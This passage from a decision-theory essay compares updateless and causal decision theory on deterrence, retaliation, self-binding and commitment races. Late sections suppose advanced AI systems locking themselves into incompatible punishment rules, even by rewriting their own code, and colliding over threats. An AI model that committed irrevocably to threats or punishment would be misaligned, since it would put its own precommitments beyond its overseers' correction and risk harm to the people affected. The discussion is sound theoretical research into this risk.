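Even a good prior doesn't settle when a policy starts to bind the agent who follows it. In the examples so far, N followed UDT from the start, so the attacker read the same procedure that N would later use to respond to him. But a government might not hear of UDT until after it had made a threat, or until the threat had failed. The attacker can also have a policy. If N gains from being known to retaliate, the attacker may gain from being known to ignore threats, and whoever settles on a policy first may get its way.

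### Converting after the threat

Suppose that N's leaders follow CDT on Monday, when they threaten to retaliate. On Tuesday the attacker studies them, correctly concludes that they would not retaliate, and launches a slow attack that nobody can call back. On Wednesday the leaders read Wei Dai's work and find it convincing. On Thursday the missiles land. UDT may now seem to require the leaders to retaliate, because a policy of retaliating was worth −15 and a policy of not retaliating −90. They would then be killing millions of people for the sake of deterrence, even though they had no deterrent when the attacker decided to launch.

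UDT does not imply this. Retaliating was worth −15 only because the attacker's reading depended on what N's decision function returned. On Tuesday he was reading leaders who followed CDT, so the output of a different function on Thursday could not affect his reading. The attack comes whatever the new function returns. The leaders therefore get −150 if they retaliate and −100 if they don't, so they should not retaliate.

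The verdict changes if the attacker foresaw the conversion. Perhaps he knew that Dai's work was on the leaders' desks and worked out what they would do after reading it. His prediction on Tuesday then depended on the function that N uses on Thursday, which N had not yet adopted. With these payoffs, N should retaliate if a policy of doing so would have cut the chance of attack by more than a third. So UDT can require a late convert to follow a policy she never chose, regardless of when she made the threat, but only if someone's prediction depended on what she would do after converting.

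A CDT agent who sees the advantages of being predictable might rewire herself to follow her best policy from then on. Rewiring can't affect the past, so CDT gives her no reason to honour predictions others have already made. If N's leaders rewired themselves on Wednesday, they would retaliate against an attacker who read them on Thursday but not against one who read them on Tuesday, even if he had foreseen the rewiring and its consequences.

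Someone could also act as though she had always been committed, out of the loyalty to her earlier self that commitment theorists favour. The online essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* calls this "cooperating with your past self". Taken literally, this would have N's leaders retaliate against any attacker they would have wanted to deter, because on Sunday they would have been glad to bind themselves. If the attacker based its prediction only on what the leaders were like before they adopted this policy, retaliating would do harm without having helped to deter the attack.

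| When the attacker read N | CDT agent who rewired herself | Convert to UDT | Agent who acts as if always committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change, without foreseeing it | Hold fire | Hold fire | Retaliate |
| Before the change, foreseeing it | Hold fire | Retaliate | Retaliate |
| After the change | Retaliate | Retaliate | Retaliate |

Some critics of CDT think the rewired agent follows a strange hybrid theory, since she treats two equally accurate predictions differently if one was made before a certain date and the other after it. A defender of CDT can answer that she was able to influence only the later prediction. The convert to UDT avoids this oddity but is more exposed to Parfit's objection. If the attacker foresaw her conversion and misjudged what it would lead to, she must choose −150 over −100 because of a policy that might have protected her before she had heard of it.

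### Being unable to bind oneself

The rewired agent does well against later attackers because she can bind herself. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) shows how much this ability can matter even when nobody is making predictions. In one of its puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he finishes within an hour. Eve likes apple, but she will lose her place in Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces.

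Suppose Eve is sure that her decision about one piece won't influence her decisions about the others. She should then take the first piece, because adding one piece can't turn a finite total into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave Eden. She could plan to stop after a million, but she would then have just as much reason to take the next one. If she could bind herself to stop there, she would have a million pieces and stay in Eden.

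Arntzenius and colleagues, who accept CDT, conclude that Eve has made no mistake and that agents like her suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each in charge of one piece. Each adviser is right to recommend taking his piece, although their combined recommendations ruin her. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that a pattern of choices can be irrational if every choice in it is rational, because people face only one choice at a time. On this view, N is unlucky if it can't bind itself to retaliate, but its leaders are right not to retaliate once the missiles have landed.

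Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, thinks that this excuses CDT too easily. He compares it to a defence of CDT's treatment of a man who must choose between two cities while Death, an excellent predictor, waits in the one he is expected to visit. On CDT, as soon as the man settles on one city, the other looks better. He would escape half the time if he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict. Meacham replies that a man with a coin is in a different situation, and we want to know what a man without one should do. Similarly, it is no defence of a theory that leads Eve to disaster to say that she would have been fine if she could bind herself. (Schwarz disagrees about the coin, and has argued that ideally rational agents need to be able to randomise.)

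Meacham accepts a weaker excuse. A theory isn't at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But some theories do avoid it, including one that he calls cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start, and it judges each complete strategy S by

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

The sum is over possible worlds w. Here iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w, and ic(w : S) is how probable w is, on her initial probabilities, if she follows S. The theory has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how one reads "if". It resembles UDT and, unlike resolute choice, doesn't require her to have made a plan.

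Cohesive decision theory in its causal form moves the time of commitment back only as far as the agent's beginning. Meacham points out that even a CDT agent who could bind herself would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor had made his prediction before she was born, because binding herself couldn't influence it. In the same way, N could not deter an attacker who made up his mind about it before N was founded.

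Some people objected to Meacham that an agent should act on what she believes now, not on what she believed at first. He answers that this assumes the standard theory, and that we should judge his theory by whether its prescriptions seem correct. By that test, N's retaliation counts against it, at least for those who share Parfit's view of the coconut. Meacham also admits that the theory gives bad advice to people who won't follow it through. An alcoholic would do best to go to the bar for the company and not drink, so the theory recommends going even if she is nearly certain to drink there. It would likewise recommend that N not pay for a retaliating machine, even if N's leaders were nearly certain to lose their nerve.

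### Theories that recommend their own replacement

Under CDT, N should become a nation that violates CDT. Demski and others think this counts against CDT, and Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, offers an argument that might explain why. He calls a decision theory self-recommending if it permits its own use, and self-undermining if it doesn't. Suppose a self-undermining theory were correct. Its verdicts about what is permissible would then be true, including the verdict that using the theory is impermissible. But it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are all true. So no self-undermining theory is correct.

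Pettigrew is discussing a simpler kind of choice, so this is not the refutation of CDT it appears to be. He follows the statistician Leonard Savage in assuming that the state of the world doesn't depend on which option a person picks. Using a theory then affects her only through the options it leads her to choose, so any bad results must come from its verdicts. In that setting, he finds that expected utility theory recommends itself, while several rivals that give extra weight to risk do not.

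When attackers can read N, N's decision theory also affects whether they attack. CDT might then be a bad theory to be known to follow even if all its verdicts are true. Similarly, a robber who fears a witness may kill someone for having a good memory for number plates, but that doesn't make the memory any worse. Pettigrew's argument does not apply to deterrence, because it infers that a theory gives wrong verdicts from the fact that using it is harmful, and that inference fails when an attacker responds to the theory itself.

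There is another reason not to treat self-undermining as fatal. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek explain in *Choosing How to Choose* that a decision theory's advice about how to choose depends on which decisions a person thinks she is likely to face. UDT fails to recommend itself to someone who expects to meet the mind police, so if one such failure refuted a theory, UDT would be refuted too. Avoiding self-undermining doesn't show much either, since Pettigrew notes that a theory that permitted everything would avoid it.

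Meacham draws a more modest conclusion. He doesn't require a theory to recommend itself to people who expect their memories to fail, their values to change or their resolve to break. But CDT and EDT sometimes recommend a different theory even to people who expect none of these things, and he counts this as a reason to look for a better one. Eve's case is more awkward for CDT than N's because nobody is responding to her disposition. Her own choices ruin her, whereas N suffers because the attacker responds to N's disposition. But a theory designed to help Eve need not tell N to retaliate. It could let people coordinate a series of future choices without giving weight to a peace that N has already lost.

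### When the other side has a policy too

UDT's verdict on N rests on the assumption that the attacker has a fixed strategy. On Parfit's island, both men can have policies, and UDT can require each of them to act in a way that leads to both their deaths.

Imagine many such islands, each with a villain who has a bomb and a victim who has a coconut. If the victim hands over the coconut, the victim loses 1 and the villain gains 1. If the bomb explodes, each of them loses 100. Half the victims follow UDT and refuse every threat, and the other half follow CDT and give in to any threat they believe. The villains are transparent. Each villain reads his victim's policy correctly 199 times in 200 and threatens only a victim he expects to give in.

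A victim who refuses faces a threat once in 200 times and then dies, so refusing is worth −0.5. A victim who gives in loses a coconut 199 times in 200, which is worth −0.995, so refusing is the better policy. A villain who carries out his threats gains a coconut from 199 of every 200 victims he threatens and blows himself up with the other one, so each threat is worth 0.495 to him on average. If he would not explode the bomb, victims would see this and ignore him, and he would gain nothing. So his best policy is to explode the bomb when somebody refuses.

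In one threat out of 200, the victim refuses, the villain sets off the bomb, and UDT calls both acts rational. Parfit's story depended on the villain forgetting whom he was dealing with, but here neither man has forgotten anything and both have accurate priors. Parfit would say that both act irrationally. A defender of UDT will say that both made good bets and lost. That answer is consistent, but it means that two rational people with true beliefs about their chances can knowingly destroy each other over a coconut.

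Which policies do best depends on details unrelated to who is in the right. If villains misread their victims more than about once in a hundred times, giving in becomes the better policy, and extortion flourishes. If villains make only one mistake in 200 but more than about two-thirds of victims refuse, so many of the threatened victims are refusers that carrying out threats is no longer worthwhile. The threats then stop, and victims lose nothing by refusing. People who adapt to what others already do can end up in either situation, so both sides have reason to fix their own policy early and let the other side adapt.

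### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what happens when everyone sees this. He considers agents who look only at the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how the situation arose. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, but also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do, so everyone wants to commit as soon as possible.

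Chicken, the game that Alice played against a predictor, shows how this goes wrong when either driver can commit first.

| | The other yields | The other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | −1 |
| Drive on | 1 | −10 |

If one driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other does best to yield, so she gets 1 and he gets −1. But she may not know whether he has already thrown out his own. Let q be the probability that he will yield. Driving on is worth q − 10(1 − q) to her and yielding is worth −(1 − q), so committing to drive on is better when q is greater than 0.9. Suppose each driver thinks the other will yield with probability 0.95. Each then expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from yielding, so both commit and both get −10.

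Both drivers are mistaken about each other, but they need not have been careless. Each may have grown up among drivers 95 per cent of whom yielded. They would avoid the crash if they knew that they reasoned the same way. Suppose two followers of UDT run the same decision function, which tells each of them to drive on with probability p. Each is as likely to win as to yield alone, and the gain from winning equals the loss from yielding alone. These cancel out, so each expects −10p² from the collisions. This is highest when p is zero, so both yield. Races are therefore a danger mainly between agents who reason differently or don't know how alike they are.

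In Kokotajlo's commitment race, an agent comes first if she commits before she learns about the other agent's commitment, regardless of clock time. She can learn about it just by thinking. If she works out that her opponent is bound to drive on, she is in the same position as someone who has seen him throw away his steering wheel, and she may regret having thought about it. Adopting an updateless theory is like making many commitments at once, so she also has a reason to adopt one early, before she has thought very much.

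Demski describes UDT in similar terms. An agent who follows it wants to move first in every game and announce rules that everyone else must react to, but she also wants to understand in detail how they will react. Two such agents can't both do this, so each tries to decide before finding out what the other has decided, and whoever makes the less informed decision wins. N faced the trade-off between learning and strategic advantage alone when it considered how to treat fanatics, but here both sides face it, and both have a reason to learn less before deciding.

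N's attacker can also commit before N does. If N would hold its fire against fanatics, an ordinary attacker has a reason to become a fanatic before N settles its policy. The fanatics in N's prior may then be people who chose to become fanatics because they expected N to hold its fire.

A race to commit can end badly even when both sides mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose there are ten units to share, and one side can use all ten while the other can use only five. The Nash solution gives them five each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives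 about 6.7 to the first and 3.3 to the second. If each side has committed to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to about 11.7, and each regards the other as a bully it must punish.

This might not happen often. Costly fights over threats are fairly rare among humans, who can seldom commit irrevocably. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is glad he couldn't actually commit to anything. He thinks commitment might be much easier for AI systems, since they could alter their own code, but he says in the essay that he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

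### Refusing to reward threats

Yudkowsky expects ideal agents to avoid these disasters. An ideal agent ignores threats, so nobody gains by threatening her. This prevents disaster if the people she meets choose their policies in response to hers. But someone may have committed himself before learning what she was like, perhaps because he expected most people to give in. He can't exploit her, but both can still end up in disaster if neither backs down. He may have committed for the same reason she did, to avoid being at a disadvantage against people who committed earlier.

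The reply also depends on both sides agreeing about what counts as a threat. Parfit's definition settles this on the island, where one man has a bomb and the other has a coconut. But in Chicken the two drivers' positions are identical, so each can describe her own commitment as a refusal to be bullied and the other's as bullying.

A gentler version makes aggression unprofitable without always resisting it. Suppose a driver who faces a committed opponent drives on with probability r and otherwise yields. The opponent's expected payoff is then 1 − 11r. If r is one in ten, he expects −0.1, which is worse than the 0 he would get if both yielded, so he has a reason not to commit. Against anyone who commits anyway, the driver expects −1.9, instead of the −1 she would get by always yielding. This is much better than certain collision, but one time in ten she must drive into a crash she could have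 avoided, for the sake of a deterrent that has just failed. Anyone who thinks it irrational for N to retaliate will think the same of her driving on, so this remedy presupposes UDT's answer to the old paradox.

It also needs opponents who notice the policy before they commit. This may be less of a problem if most of the agents a bully might meet have defences of this kind, learned or inherited. Bullying would then mostly lead to damaging fights, and someone who knew this would not start. But if most agents give in, the same reasoning favours committing early, so the remedy works best in a population that has already adopted it.

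### Thinking first and committing later

One of Soto's readers proposed an agent who updates on calculations but not on observations. She could think about her opponent without fear of regretting it, but she might work out that he is committed to driving on. She would take that as given and yield, so he would win. If she had instead seen his steering wheel land on the road, she would not update, and might drive on. He would therefore prefer that she predict his commitment rather than see it. The proposal removes her reason to stay ignorant by letting anyone she can predict take advantage of her. It works only if other agents either don't exploit this or update in the same way.

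She might instead choose what to think about, for example by continuing to learn mathematics, history and bargaining theory while putting off detailed study of what hostile agents might have committed to. This assumes that she can recognise dangerous subjects before she has learned much about them, and that nobody forces her to decide in the meantime.

A protocol called Boomerang tries to delay the commitments themselves. Everybody publishes commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records the order they arrive in. No commitment binds until a fixed period has passed. Before then, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. This decision may depend on the decisions of parties that committed earlier, but not on those of parties that committed later.

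Suppose Alice commits to driving on and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her announcement. In an ordinary race they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers. She can't make her decision depend on his, and both of them know this, so it is natural for her to stand firm and for him to give way. She then gets 1 and he gets −1, instead of −10 each. A further rule lets them use the waiting period to look for a better bargain, such as both stopping and Bob paying Alice a little.

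The protocol helps only if nobody can easily commit outside it. Someone could bypass it by announcing his decision and paying a trusted agent to seal it for him, or by building a reputation for driving on even when he came second. Alice also still wins because she was a second faster. The protocol replaces many races with a single one at the start and makes losing it survivable. It doesn't help agents who only predict each other and never exchange messages, which is where updateless theories differ most from CDT.

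### Making collisions less costly

Safe Pareto improvements, by contrast, leave open who should win. In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A safe one does this no matter how the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they can accept it without agreeing on how the conflict would have gone. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between advanced AI systems, published a research agenda on the subject in April 2026.

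Suppose the two drivers agree that if neither yields, both will brake at the last moment and pay a fine worth 3 to each of them. They then lose 3 instead of 10 if they would have collided, and nothing changes if one or both would have yielded. The agreement works only if the drivers go on choosing as though they would still lose 10 when neither yields. With a fine of 3, driving on is the better choice whenever q is greater than two-thirds, rather than 0.9. Two drivers who each put q at 0.8 would both have yielded before the agreement, but if they respond to the smaller loss, they will both drive on and pay the fine.

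So the drivers must bind themselves, or the agents who act for them, to ignore the fact that collisions have become less harmful. Each must also trust that the other has done so. This is also a commitment, and they must make it before the race has gone too far for them to agree on anything. It is easier to make than a commitment to drive on, because neither driver has to give up an advantage. It also reduces what they lose if every other remedy fails.

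*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, is optimistic that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid such races. Whether it could depends largely on when systems make their commitments. Very capable systems that could inspect one another, and had not yet committed to anything, would have every reason to agree on a way of avoiding collisions. But a system might make its first commitments while it was still fairly ignorant, and becoming more intelligent later would not undo them. Soto adds that a superintelligence's opponents may be as hard to understand as it is, so its knowledge of bargaining may never get far ahead of the bargaining problems it faces. He thinks it less than 50 per cent likely that such systems could easily coordinate without races. Kokotajlo has since written that he expects them to manage at least as well as humans do,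 although he still treats the problem as one of his highest priorities.

### Failed threats and rival equilibria

The old paradox and the race can each occur without the other. When N faces an attacker with a fixed strategy, nobody is racing, and N's leaders still have to decide whether to choose −150 over −100. Once two CDT drivers have locked their steering wheels by machine, neither has any choice left, so neither can choose irrationally, but they still collide. Even if we settled whether N should retaliate, we still would not know which driver ought to yield.

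Chicken has two Nash equilibria in which one driver yields and the other drives on, and each driver prefers a different one. Game theorists call settling on one of them equilibrium selection. Choosing policies instead of acts doesn't determine which equilibrium the drivers reach. "Always drive on" is the best policy against someone who yields and the worst against someone with the same policy. A driver's prior about the other driver will favour one policy or another, but two drivers with different histories can reasonably have priors that favour incompatible policies.

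For a single agent, then, the timing of commitment mostly changes when the paradox arises. A CDT agent who rewires herself has good reason to do so, and afterwards does things that are irrational by CDT's standards, as Parfit described. A convert to UDT acts rationally by the standards of the theory she now holds, but she still faces Parfit's objection whenever somebody foresaw what she would become.

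With two agents, timing adds a separate problem, which UDT makes harder to avoid because its followers can commit just by accepting an argument, while a CDT agent has to find a machine or a way of rewiring herself, and may fail. Once both drivers have committed, each can see that she would lose 1 by yielding and will lose 10 by driving on, so each is now in N's position. Two CDT drivers who could see each other and still steer would swerve in time, but two closed-minded followers of UDT who each started from 0.95 would drive on and lose 10 each.
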